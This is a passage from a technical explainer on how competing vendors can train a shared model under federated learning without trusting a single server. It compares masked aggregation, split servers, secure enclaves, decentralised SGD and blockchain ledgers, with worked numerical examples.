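5. The operator joins the fragments into a key that decrypts only the agreed weighted sum for that round.

If the vendors agree on weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, C can obtain only 4.4. It can't secretly credit itself with extra records. If it shows A a table that includes A but shows B one that omits A, the key fragments do not fit together. The round labels also stop it from mixing old and new updates to isolate a vendor.

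With five participants and a digit-recognition model, training took about as long as it did without protection. It took 70% less time than with a standard form of homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it can't read. However, Xu and colleagues ran everything on one machine, so their timings leave out network delays.

The arrangement gives every vendor a veto, because training stops if one of them withholds its fragments. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody will abuse this. The arrangement also doesn't prevent collusion in a small group. If C operates the server and B helps it, the two can still subtract their own updates from the total to recover A's.

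### Dividing the server

Averaging treats each parameter separately, so several servers can split the work. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM, 2021) presents TRUDA, in which the participants agree on a secret map that assigns each parameter to one of several aggregators. They also shuffle the parameters in every round. The aggregators return averages without knowing which parameters they belong to, and the participants put the model back together.

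Cheng and colleagues tried two published reconstruction attacks on 1,000 small images. Given the complete update, the attacks produced recognisable pictures in 66.6% and 83.7% of cases. They produced none when given 60% of the update, or the complete update in shuffled order. But both attacks were designed for complete, ordered updates, and an attacker who expected fragments might do better. In the earlier machine example, a vendor sent the gradients 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. An aggregator that received only the first and last, and knew which was which, could still divide 0.6 by 0.2 and learn that the machine was 3 years old.

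Most tests took between 4% and 45% longer than with an ordinary server. For instance, training a document classifier with eight participants took 2.85 hours instead of 2.46.

TRUDA has a more serious weakness for competing vendors. Cheng and colleagues assume that participants are benign, and every participant holds the map and the shuffling key. If C ran all the aggregators, it could undo both protections. Even if it ran only one, it could unshuffle the fragment of A's update that it received. Splitting the server helps only if different organisations run the parts and do not pool what they see.

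Some newer designs have the servers check one another. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold overlapping shares of the updates and compare fingerprints of the new model, which exposes a server that tampers with the total. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses two servers and assumes that they never collude. A and C might run one each, since rivals have some reason not to share what they learn, but B would have to trust them not to collude.

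Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026), in *ERIS*, give the aggregation to the participants themselves. A, B and C would each average a third of the parameters, and the reassembled model would be the same as a central server's. Fenoglio and colleagues prove a limit on what a single aggregator can learn about participant $k$'s data:

$$I_k \le n \, T \, \frac{p}{A} \, C_{\max}$$

Here $I_k$ is the amount of information, $n$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of rounds, and $A$ the number of aggregators. Participants send a fraction $p$ of the parameters, which is 1 without compression, and $C_{\max}$ is the most that any one parameter can reveal in a round. Three equal aggregators reduce the limit to a third of its value for one server, but if two of them collude, it rises to two-thirds. The formula gives only an upper limit, which depends on $C_{\max}$ and so varies with the model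 and the data.

In one experiment, ten participants trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to write summaries. An attacker tried to tell whether particular texts had been in the training data, which guessing would get right half the time. The attacker was right 97.9% of the time when it saw whole updates, 70.6% when it controlled one of ten aggregators, and 60.5% when it saw only the final model. The summaries were as good as those from a model trained with an ordinary server. Three vendors should expect less protection, because each aggregator would see a third of every update instead of a tenth.

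Fenoglio and colleagues calculate that, with the traffic shared, distributing this model would take at least 468 seconds per round instead of 5,200, excluding the time needed to set up connections and synchronise the participants. ERIS has no separate operator, so it could equally count as decentralised training.

### Hardware that proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's memory encrypted so that, in principle, even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The chip's manufacturer certifies the signing key.

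TRUDA runs its aggregators in such environments. A separate attestation server checks the chip's certificates and a fingerprint of the firmware, then places a secret key in the aggregator's protected memory. Before joining, a participant sends the aggregator a random number, which only a machine with that key can sign correctly. The participant then opens an encrypted connection and sends its updates.

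This can restrain an operator more broadly than masks can. The vendors could write the weights, the deadlines and the rule for choosing the final version into the program, and send nothing to a machine running any other program. They would have to trust the chip's maker, whoever runs the attestation server, and their own reading of the program.

Google's newer keyboard system shows that protected hardware can handle training on a large scale. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) applied such hardware to several organisations' documents. A protected server at Flower Labs, a federated-learning company, collected passages from four separate medical text collections and used them to answer questions. Answers took 43 or 44 seconds with a small language model on an ordinary processor, and about 25 seconds with a much larger model on a protected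 Nvidia graphics chip. The experiment did not train a model, and neither example involves competing vendors training one jointly.

Stripelis and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as memory traffic. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one such attack, TEE.fail. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and takes control of the operating system's core. The attack takes three minutes, and SecurityWeek puts the cost of the device at under $1,000.

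The researchers extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems. According to their statement in The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines, and they could use those keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips as well. Someone with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Two related attacks from the previous month worked only on an older type of memory.

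An operator has physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an outside hacker would struggle to get. If C keeps the machine in its own building, attestation offers A and B rather weak protection against a determined C. Attestation is more convincing in a large cloud company's data centre, where C would need an accomplice on the staff. Software flaws remain a risk even there. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat one of AMD's main protections. Combining hardware with masks would limit the damage, since an intruder would find only masked updates and their sum.

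### A neutral host

The vendors could also let an organisation that does not compete with any of them run the server. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement built for three British supercomputers, two in Bristol and one in Cambridge. The server ran on a rented Amazon machine that belonged to none of the sites. Each site kept its data and login credentials inside its own boundary and opened the connection to the server itself, so no site had to accept connections from outside.

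The server needed little computing power, but it had to stay reachable throughout. Most of the waste came from the two fast systems finishing each round's training in seconds and then waiting about nine minutes for the slow one. A federation that waits for every system would have this problem wherever it put the server.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the host still sees the updates and some information about the training, and that every site must accept this. They add that privacy techniques make outside hosting acceptable in more cases. Their test used standard public images and public research institutions, so it shows that the design works technically but not whether rivals would agree to it.

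Putting the server on a neutral machine also doesn't make its operator neutral. C could rent the same Amazon server, keep the administrator's password and have nearly all the powers it would have in its own building. The vendors need an independent organisation to hold the password, and they have to pay it and agree on its instructions. Such a host has little reason to favour C or study A's customers, but hackers could break into it, a court could order it to hand over what it holds, and C might buy it.

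### Which objections remain

The safeguards deal with different reasons for refusing a server. In the table, masks include a check that everyone received the same model.

| Reason for refusal | Masks | DeTrust-FL | Split servers | Trusted hardware | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reads updates | Prevented unless vendors collude | Prevented unless vendors collude | Limited to fragments | Prevented while the hardware holds | Less motive |
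| Operator changes weights | Only if vendors check the sum | Prevented | Limited to its fragment | Prevented by an agreed program | Less motive |
| Operator excludes a vendor | Still possible | Prevented for agreed rounds | Harder | Still possible by cutting its connection | Less motive |
| Server shuts down | Still possible | Still possible | Others may take over | Still possible | Still possible |
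| Rivals get a better model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Masks also reduce the legal risk of using a server in another country, because a court can't obtain individual updates the operator never had. None of these safeguards controls what happens to the finished model. The dual-server paper lists unauthorised resale by the server as a threat, but in ordinary federated averaging every vendor also has a copy it could sell, so the vendors would have to rely on a contract.

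A cautious federation could combine an independent host, protected hardware, masks and a rule that every member must take part. C could then read A's update only with B's help, unless C found a way to tamper with the model. If A still refused to join, it would probably be because the host could shut the service down or because A's rivals would get a better model. Decentralised training can help only with the first of these problems.

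## How can a model be trained without a central server?

Participants can train a model without a central server by sending their models to one another and averaging what they receive. No outside host can then shut the training down, and if one participant leaves, the others can continue.

The standard method is decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent (D-PSGD). "Stochastic" means that each training step uses a random batch of records instead of the full dataset. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, studied the method for speed rather than trust. When many machines in a data centre report to one server, messages queue up there, and the researchers wanted to know whether training would be faster if the machines communicated directly with each other.

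### One round of D-PSGD

A participant's neighbours are those with which it exchanges models. The pattern of these links is the topology. A round goes like this:

1. Each participant takes a training step on a batch of its own records.
2. It sends the resulting model to its neighbours.
3. It averages its own model with the ones it receives, and starts the next round from the result.

In symbols, participant $i$'s next model is

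$$w_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\left(w_j^{t} - \eta \, \nabla F_j(w_j^{t})\right)$$

The part in brackets is participant $j$'s model after its training step, with learning rate $\eta$. Participant $i$ gives that model the weight $W_{ij}$, which is zero if $i$ and $j$ have no link. These weights form the mixing matrix $W$. Lian and colleagues put the averaging before the training step so that a machine can exchange models while it computes its gradient, but their mathematical guarantee holds for either order.

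Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, set out the conditions that researchers usually place on $W$. No weight is negative, and the rest amount to this:

- Each row adds up to 1. If all participants already hold the same model, averaging then leaves it unchanged.
- Each column adds up to 1. Every model then has the same total influence, and averaging does not shift the overall mean.
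- The matrix is symmetric, so A gives B's model the same weight as B gives A's.
- Every participant can reach every other, if necessary through intermediaries.
- Repeated averaging must remove all disagreement. Two vendors that simply swapped models would meet the other conditions, but values of 0 and 12 would change places for ever.

The column condition gives all participants equal weight, however many records they have. To weight by records instead, each vendor can multiply its loss by a factor proportional to its number of records before training. For the three vendors with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, the factors would be 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. Each vendor applies its own factor, so the others have to trust it to use the right one.

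### Four vendors in a ring

Suppose that a fourth vendor, D, joins A, B and C, and that they form a ring in which A exchanges models with B and D, B with A and C, and so on. Each vendor gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each neighbour's:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 0 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one parameter has the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 at the four vendors. If we leave out the training steps for now, A's new value is (12 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 5.33.

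| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| After one round | 5.33 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 | 6 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 5.33 | 5.78 | 6.22 | 6.67 | 6 | 1.33 |

The mean stays at 6, and the disagreement falls to a third of its previous value in each round. A and C never exchange anything directly, but C's value reaches A through B and D in the second round.

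### How fast the models come together

Larger rings take much longer. Any disagreement is a mixture of patterns, and each pattern shrinks by a fixed factor per round. These factors are the eigenvalues of $W$, apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that corresponds to full agreement. The spectral gap measures how fast the slowest pattern shrinks:

$$\text{spectral gap} = 1 - \max_{i \ge 2} |\lambda_i|$$

A gap of 1 means that one round produces complete agreement, and a gap near 0 means that agreement takes very many rounds. For a ring of $n$ participants with weights of one third, the eigenvalues are

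$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi k/n)}{3}, \quad k = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$$

With four participants, all of them except the 1 are either 1/3 or −1/3, so the gap is 2/3. With 36 participants, the largest is about 0.99 and the gap only about 0.01. A disagreement that varies gradually around that ring shrinks by 1% per round. *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (2022) gives the general rule that a ring's gap shrinks with the square of its size, so doubling a large ring cuts the gap to about a quarter. (Takezawa and colleagues square the eigenvalues before subtracting, which gives about 0.02 for the ring of 36.)

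In a full mesh, every participant exchanges models with every other. Each can compute the exact average in a single round, but the mesh needs $n(n-1)/2$ links, or 630 for 36 participants. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) recommends a compromise in which participants are numbered around a circle and each exchanges models with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places away.

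| 36 participants | Models sent per round | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut the slowest disagreement to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 72 | 0.01 | About 226 |
| Exponential graph | 216 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Full mesh | 1,260 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate central server | 72 | – | 1 |

Ying and colleagues also show that participants can contact one partner at a time and still reach the exact average, if the number of participants is a power of two. In the example, each vendor first averages its value with the next vendor's in the ring, which gives 2, 6, 10 and 6. Each then averages its new value with that of the vendor two places away, and all four get 6.

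The choice of network layout makes little difference to traffic in a small group of vendors. Three vendors in a ring form a full mesh, because each connects to both of the others. They send six models per round, the same number as with a separate server that receives three models and returns three. Four vendors in a full mesh send 12 models instead of 8. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) reports that total traffic grows in proportion to the number of participants when they use a server, and to the square of that number in a full mesh. For 100 organisations, a full mesh sends 9,900 models per round, compared with 200 when using a server.

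A federation of three or four vendors can usually use a full mesh and get the exact average a server would compute in every round. But each vendor then receives every other vendor's model, which only the server received before.

### When the vendors' data differ

Training steps pull each model towards its owner's customers, and averaging pulls the models back together. Unless the averaging is complete, some disagreement remains.

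Suppose the parameter values that best suit the four vendors' customers are 0, 4, 8 and 12. In each training step, every vendor moves its parameter a tenth of the way to its own best value, then averages the result with its neighbours' in the ring. A central server would give all four vendors a value of 6. Without one, their models settle at 5.86, 5.76, 6.24 and 6.14, a difference few vendors would mind.

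In a ring of 36 vendors, the result depends on which vendors are neighbours. If the best values rise smoothly from 0 to 12 around the ring and fall back again, the models settle at values between about 0.6 and 11.4, so the vendors gain little over training alone. If vendors with best values of 0 and 12 alternate, every model settles within 0.2 of 6. Smaller training steps also bring the models closer together, though training takes longer. With steps of a hundredth instead of a tenth, the range in the smooth case narrows to between about 3 and 9.

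Takezawa and colleagues explain why the topology matters so much more when data differ. They prove an upper limit on the error that remains after a given number of rounds, and one part of it depends on

$$a\,\sigma^2 + b\,\zeta^2, \quad \text{with } a = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{q_2}{1-q_2} + \dots + \frac{q_n}{1-q_n}\right) \text{ and } b = \frac{1-p}{p^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise from random batches, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the participants' gradients differ, $q_i$ is the square of the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $p$ is the spectral gap computed from the squared eigenvalues. For the ring of 36, the formula multiplies the noise by about 4 and the differences between participants by about 2,400. For the ring of four, both multipliers are below 0.15.

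Older theory used only the spectral gap, which gives a noise multiplier of about 49 for the ring of 36. It therefore predicted slow training on sparse networks even when participants had similar data, but experiments repeatedly contradicted this. The newer formula fits those experiments better.

In *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Milasheuski, Nicoli and Savazzi (2026) measured what participants with different data gain from taking part. They divided pictures of clothing unevenly among 8, 32 or 77 participants and fixed the links between them in advance.

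| Average accuracy | 8 participants | 32 participants | 77 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 65.7% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Sending to half the neighbours, chosen at random | 81.0% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Sending to half the neighbours, chosen by network position | 82.4% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| Sending to all neighbours | 86.4% | 84.1% | 76.8% |

With half the messages, participants still got most of the benefit. Choosing neighbours with similar data worked worst, giving 76.2% with eight participants. This fits the ring example, where the models stayed far apart when similar vendors were next to each other. A vendor that exchanged models only with companies like itself would probably lose part of the gain. The experiment did not test training with a central server, so it shows only that decentralised training beats training alone.

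### Rotating, relaying and dividing the work

D-PSGD removes the server's role altogether. Other designs keep the role and move it around or split it up.

**A rotating aggregator.** *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) presents Plexus, a system in which a different participant averages the trained models each round. All participants hold the same membership list. For each round, they feed every member's name and the round number into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. The members with the lowest numbers form the group for that round. Everyone can work out the group independently, so nobody has to announce it. The group members train the model and send their results to the member with the fastest connection, which averages them and passes the new model to the next group.

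The aggregator receives every model in its round, so it sees what a central server would until the next aggregator takes over. Dhasade and colleagues point out that in a large network, a curious participant can't easily obtain the same member's updates repeatedly. Three vendors would have much less protection, since each would see everyone's models every third round. They would also need a different rule for choosing the aggregator. If all three join every round, the Plexus rule always picks the vendor with the fastest connection, which then becomes a permanent server. The vendors could take turns instead, and they could mask their updates as they would with a central server.

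The model can also travel in a **relay**, with each participant training it on its own records before passing it to the next. No participant sees everyone's models as a server would, because each handover involves only one. In *Decentralized Federated Averaging via Random Walk*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) send several copies along random routes at the same time and average them at intervals. They use this method because a model that visits several participants between averaging rounds does not drift towards any one participant's data. When participants' data differ greatly, they report test accuracy about 38% higher than with federated averaging, without extra traffic for the busiest device. A relay is slow because each participant has to wait for the one before it.

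In a relay, a vendor could also take the model and do nothing in return. *DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the recipient first pay a deposit worth more than the model, which it gets back after honest training. A recipient that never trains loses the deposit, so it has in effect bought the model. The previous owner also pays a deposit, because it might hand over a fake. The system records all this on a blockchain, and *DeRelayL* tests the incentives only in numerical simulations. Competing companies could write similar penalties into a contract.

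Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani's regional design uses several servers, but each still has a full view of the participants in its own region. ERIS avoids this by having each participant average only a share of the parameters. Dhasade and colleagues also consider using several aggregators per round, mainly to spread the traffic, and note that this would require more coordination.

### Accuracy, traffic and time compared with a server

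Lian and colleagues compared D-PSGD with training through a central server, and with a standard data-centre method in which machines jointly compute an exact average. They trained image classifiers on up to 112 graphics processors. All three methods took about the same time on a fast network. On slow networks, D-PSGD was up to ten times faster, and it needed about as many passes through the data as central training.

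In another test, groups of 4, 8 and 16 machines trained a 32-layer network on a standard set of small photographs. D-PSGD's error rates were 7.15%, 7.46% and 7.35%, compared with a published figure of 7.51% for the same network. In the groups of 4 and 8, which were connected in rings, each machine used about 22 megabytes per second. In the group of 16, each machine also had a link to the one opposite, and its traffic rose to 33 megabytes per second. The researchers divided one dataset among the machines, so these results are weak evidence of how D-PSGD would perform for vendors with different customers.

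In gossip learning, each phone regularly sends its model to a random neighbour without waiting for the others. The recipient averages it with its own model, giving more weight to whichever has trained on more examples, and then trains the averaged model. *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2019) is an early comparison of this method with federated averaging under realistic phone conditions.

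The researchers simulated 100 and 1,000 phones learning to recognise spam, handwritten digits and physical activities, and gave federated averaging and gossip learning the same total traffic. Federated averaging did better when participants sent complete models. When they sent only a random tenth of the parameters, gossip learning did better on two of the three datasets and about as well on the other. But the server still sent complete models back to the phones, so federated averaging benefited less from the compression. Federated averaging coped better with phones that dropped out, because a returning phone immediately received the latest model. This would help vendors less, because they are nearly always online.

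Dhasade and colleagues found a larger disadvantage to decentralised training at a similar scale. With 1,000 simulated phones and evenly divided photographs, training with a central server reached higher accuracy than D-PSGD, and in less time. They attribute this to the differences that remain between models after incomplete averaging. Participants in this test took five training steps between exchanges, while those in Lian and colleagues' 2017 experiments averaged after every step, which may partly explain why the earlier experiments showed no such disadvantage.

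Plexus avoids the problem because its aggregator averages all the models it receives. Its accuracy and traffic were similar to a central server's. Compared with the best decentralised alternative on each of three tasks, it reached the same accuracy 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and with 16 to 292 times less traffic. Much of the saving came from having only 13 participants train in each round, whereas all of them trained continually under the alternatives, so a federation of three would not save anything this way.

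*Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison closest in size to a group of vendors. It simulated three to eight participants training a small network on handwritten digits for ten rounds. Each participant was connected to all the others and had an equal share of the data.

| | Accuracy, 3 participants | Time | Accuracy, 8 participants | Time |
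|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | 94.5% | 18 min | 89.8% | 22 min |
| Full mesh | 97.8% | 43 min | 97.2% | 31 min |
| Rotating aggregator | 96.3% | 31 min | 97.1% | 40 min |

Medjadji and colleagues conclude that decentralised training is more accurate and central training is faster. The difference in accuracy is hard to believe because, with equal shares of data and a full mesh, all participants compute the same average that a server would, so they should end up with the same model. The researchers attribute the server's poorer results in larger groups to each participant having less data, but participants in the mesh had equally little. They also report the most traffic for the central server, although eight participants should need 56 model transfers per round in a mesh and only 16 with a server. The most likely explanation is that the simulator ran or measured the three designs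 differently.

*Evaluation Framework for Centralized and Decentralized Aggregation Algorithm in Federated Systems* (2025) also found decentralised variants more accurate, on the same digits and on pictures of clothing. Neither result is a good reason to expect that removing the server will improve the model. Three or four vendors in a full mesh should get the same accuracy as with a server. With four or more vendors, the mesh should create somewhat more traffic than a server would. A large, sparse federation whose members have different data is likely to lose some accuracy or need more rounds.

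### What the vendors still have to agree on

A server normally hands out the model and the training program. Without one, all participants must have matching versions before they begin. The D-PSGD algorithm takes the starting parameters, the learning rate, the mixing matrix and the number of rounds as given. Dhasade and colleagues likewise assume that participants have exchanged the model's specification and all training settings beforehand.

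All the models must have exactly the same architecture, because averaging combines each parameter with its counterpart in the other models. If A adds a layer, B has no matching parameters to average with it. As in federated averaging, the vendors must also start from the same parameters. They can agree on a random number and use the same program to generate the starting parameters from it.

The participants' software must use the same message format and follow the same timetable. In D-PSGD, each participant waits for its neighbours in every round, so one slow vendor delays the others. Gossip learning avoids the wait, but participants then sometimes average with outdated models.

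The vendors need rules for failures. If D drops out of the ring of four, A and C each lose the model that made up a third of their average. They can add that third to the weight of their own models, so every row and column still sums to 1, and training continues along the line from A to B to C. If B then fails too, A and C have no link left, so the vendors need to agree in advance on replacement links and how long to wait before using them.

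The participants also have to decide which model or models to treat as the final result. Lian and colleagues average all the models once more after the last round, although they consider any single participant's model a good approximation of the average. Vendors with different customers may prefer to keep their own slightly different versions. Gabrielli and colleagues want designers to state at the start whether they are aiming for one common model or several individual ones, because the choice affects how to judge the training's success.

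## What does a shared ledger add, and who controls it?

Vendors that train without a server have no common log. If vendor A says it sent an update in round 40 and B says none arrived, or if C continues from an older model than the other two, each vendor has only its own files as evidence. Some designs therefore add a permissioned ledger, a shared record that only approved members can write to, with copies kept by several of them.

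Federations with a server need such a record too. Lo, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems*, recommend a registry that matches each participant's model with the version of the shared model it belongs to. They found this registry in four real-world applications but in none of the research papers they reviewed. An operator can easily keep such a registry. Without an operator, the participants have to agree on its contents. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's decentralised training software, Swarm Learning, includes a blockchain mainly for this reason, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*.

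A blockchain is a ledger with entries grouped into blocks. Each block contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the match with the next block, and anyone with a copy can see the mismatch. Members called validators check and sign new blocks. In a proof-of-authority ledger, the validators are a fixed set of known organisations or machines.

### A round in OrbitChain

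Elmahallawy and Akbarfam (2025), in *Decentralized Trust for Space AI*, designed OrbitChain for competing satellite companies that want to train a shared model on their images. A satellite typically passes over its owner's ground station only a few times a day, for five to ten minutes. In OrbitChain it reports instead to high-altitude platforms, stations about 20 kilometres up that have a better view of passing satellites. The platforms combine the updates and also act as validators. A round goes like this:

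1. A satellite that comes into view of a platform downloads the current model and trains it on its own images.
2. It encrypts the result, signs it with its owner's key, and attaches the owner's name, the time and the amount of data it used.
3. The platform computes a hash of this package and proposes the hash as a ledger entry. The package itself goes into separate storage, which keeps the ledger small.
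4. The other validators check the entry and sign it. Once enough of them have signed, the entry is final.
5. The platform decrypts the updates from its satellites and averages them.
6. The platforms exchange their averages, combine them into a new shared model, and record its hash and the list of contributors.

In step 5, the aggregation weight of satellite $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k \, r_k \, e^{-\lambda a_k}}{\sum_j n_j \, r_j \, e^{-\lambda a_j}}$$

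Here $n_k$ is the number of records, $r_k$ a reputation score, $a_k$ the age of the update, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old updates lose influence. Suppose vendors A, B and C, with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, send equally fresh updates, but C's reputation score is 0.5 while A and B each have 1. The weights become 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the parameter from the earlier example comes to about 4.14 instead of 4.4. Elmahallawy and Akbarfam do not explain how to calculate the reputation score. Whoever sets it would have much of an operator's influence over the weights.

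The ledger does not hide updates from the platforms either. In the paper's main formula, a platform decrypts each update separately before averaging, so it sees what a central server would see from the satellites that report to it. If A's satellite reports to a platform that C owns, C can read A's update. The paper also describes an optional version in which several platforms must combine their keys to decrypt anything.

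### What the simulation measured

Elmahallawy and Akbarfam simulated three vendors, each with 21 satellites and three platforms. They named the vendors Kuiper, OneWeb and Starlink but invented the orbits and fleet sizes. They tested the ledger separately, with five validators and 1,000 blocks. On average, a block became final after 0.16 seconds when it needed one signature, 0.26 seconds when it needed three, and 0.35 seconds when it needed all five. The validators were small web programs standing in for the platforms, so real ones might be slower. But the platforms spend 10 to 30 minutes collecting updates in each round, so even a much slower ledger would hardly delay training.

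Joint training was faster than training alone. In one test, each satellite had an equal share of 2,100 aerial photographs, and the platforms collected updates for 10 minutes per round. The joint model reached 80% accuracy in 570 minutes, while the fastest single vendor needed 700 minutes and the next needed 920. The paper's headline figure, a saving of up to 30 hours, seems to come from a harder test in which each satellite had images from only two categories and each collection period lasted 30 minutes. In that test, the joint model reached 80% after about 1,200 minutes, while some vendors training alone had reached only 65% to 78% after 3,000 minutes.

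These savings are evidence that collaboration helps, but they don't show that the ledger adds anything. The joint model learned from three times as many satellites as any single vendor's model, and a central server that averaged the same updates should have done just as well. Elmahallawy and Akbarfam list joint training without a blockchain as one of their baselines but report no result for it.

They also claim that OrbitChain prevents manipulated contributions from affecting the shared model. Their list of threats includes vendors that falsify information about their updates, platforms that suppress updates, and outsiders who tamper with the links. But they did not run any of these attacks, so the claim rests only on the design.

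### How many signatures are enough?

The number of signatures that make an entry final is called the quorum. OrbitChain's rule for the quorum $q$, with $n$ validators of which $f$ may be dishonest, is

$$q > \frac{n+f}{2}$$

If one of five validators is dishonest, $q$ must be more than 3, so four must sign. Another formula in the paper, two-thirds of the validators rounded up, also gives four. Yet Elmahallawy and Akbarfam recommend three signatures and say this tolerates one dishonest validator.

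Requiring three of five validators to sign each entry does not prevent conflicting entries, because two groups of three may have only one member in common. Suppose validators 1, 2 and 3 sign an entry that credits C with 6,000 records, while 3, 4 and 5 sign another for the same round that credits it with 12,000. If validator 3 is dishonest, it can sign both and show each group only one. Both entries then have enough signatures, and the vendors no longer have the single agreed record that the ledger was meant to provide.

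Any two groups of $q$ validators out of $n$ share at least $2q - n$ members, so two quorums of four out of five share at least three. At most one of those three is dishonest, so at least two would refuse to sign conflicting entries.

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Average time per block | Smallest overlap between two groups | Validators that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 s | 0 | 4 |
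| 3 | 0.26 s | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Not tested | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.35 s | 5 | 0 |

Collecting four signatures would probably take about 0.3 seconds, so speed is not a reason to require only three. Requiring all five would let any one validator stop the ledger by refusing to sign.

For the ledger to keep working when $f$ validators stay silent, the quorum can be at most $n - f$. Combined with the rule above, this gives $n > 3f$, so a ledger needs at least four validators to withstand one dishonest one. *Proof of authority consensus*, in the documentation for the ledger software Besu, gives the same minimum. It warns that with three validators or fewer, entries may not be final if someone acts in bad faith.

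If A, B and C each run one validator and two signatures are enough, a dishonest vendor can get conflicting entries accepted. If all three must sign, any one of them can halt the ledger. To avoid both problems, they need a fourth validator, run either by an outsider they must all trust to some extent or by one of the three, which would then have two votes.

The paper on OrbitChain does not state who owns its five validators. If three vendors own all of them, at least one vendor must have two or more. With a quorum of four, that vendor could stop the ledger by withholding its signatures. With a quorum of three, it would need at most one other validator's signature to approve whatever it liked. Vendors should therefore check who owns each validator as well as how many signatures the quorum requires.

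### Swarm Learning and UnifyFL

Swarm Learning uses its ledger to admit members and to choose who does the averaging. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) introduced the system, a joint project of HPE and medical researchers. A new member enrols through a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, then downloads the model and trains it on its own records. At regular intervals the members exchange their parameters, and an elected leader merges them. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, notes that the leader is still a central server, although the members elect it and it changes during training. *Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer*, a study that used the HPE software with three participants,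 reports that the ledger holds information about the state of the training.

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the method on more than 16,400 records of gene activity in blood, taken from 127 studies, and on more than 95,000 chest X-rays. They divided the data among 3 to 32 simulated participants. The shared model generally did better than the models that participants trained alone. In the leukaemia tests, it matched or nearly matched a model trained on all the data in one place. All the participants were programs on two HPE servers, so these results support the training method but provide little evidence about how independent organisations would manage a ledger together.

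S, Bhadauria and colleagues (2025) designed *UnifyFL* for organisations that already run their own federations, such as carmakers that each train a model across their own vehicles. They argue that such companies would not agree on who should run a central aggregator. UnifyFL therefore has no leader, and it does not require a single shared model. Each organisation places its model in shared storage and records the file's address on the ledger. The storage system derives the address from the file's contents, so nobody can replace the model without changing the address. A smart contract then picks more than half of the organisations at random to score the model on their own test data. Each organisation uses the scores to decide which models to average with its own.

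This largely avoids arguments over aggregation weights, because A and C can each favour models that suit their own customers. It also lets each organisation fetch the others' models, which UnifyFL does not protect with encryption or added noise.

Unlike the OrbitChain paper, this one includes a comparison with central aggregation. Four simulated organisations trained a model to sort images into 200 categories:

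| | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Central aggregator | 36.8% | 6,230 s |
| UnifyFL, without waiting for slower members | 33.8% to 34.3% | 4,084 to 4,231 s |
| UnifyFL, with waiting, three members that collaborated | 35.0% to 36.5% | 6,380 s |
| UnifyFL, with waiting, one member that used only its own model | 22.1% | 6,380 s |

UnifyFL was faster only when organisations did not wait for one another, and it then lost some accuracy. The ledger did not cause either difference, because the central design in this comparison also uses a blockchain. These larger runs used a local test version of Ethereum, the blockchain platform on which UnifyFL is built. S and colleagues also found that the ledger software used 0.2% of a processor's time and 6 megabytes of memory, far less than the training itself.

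### What an entry can prove

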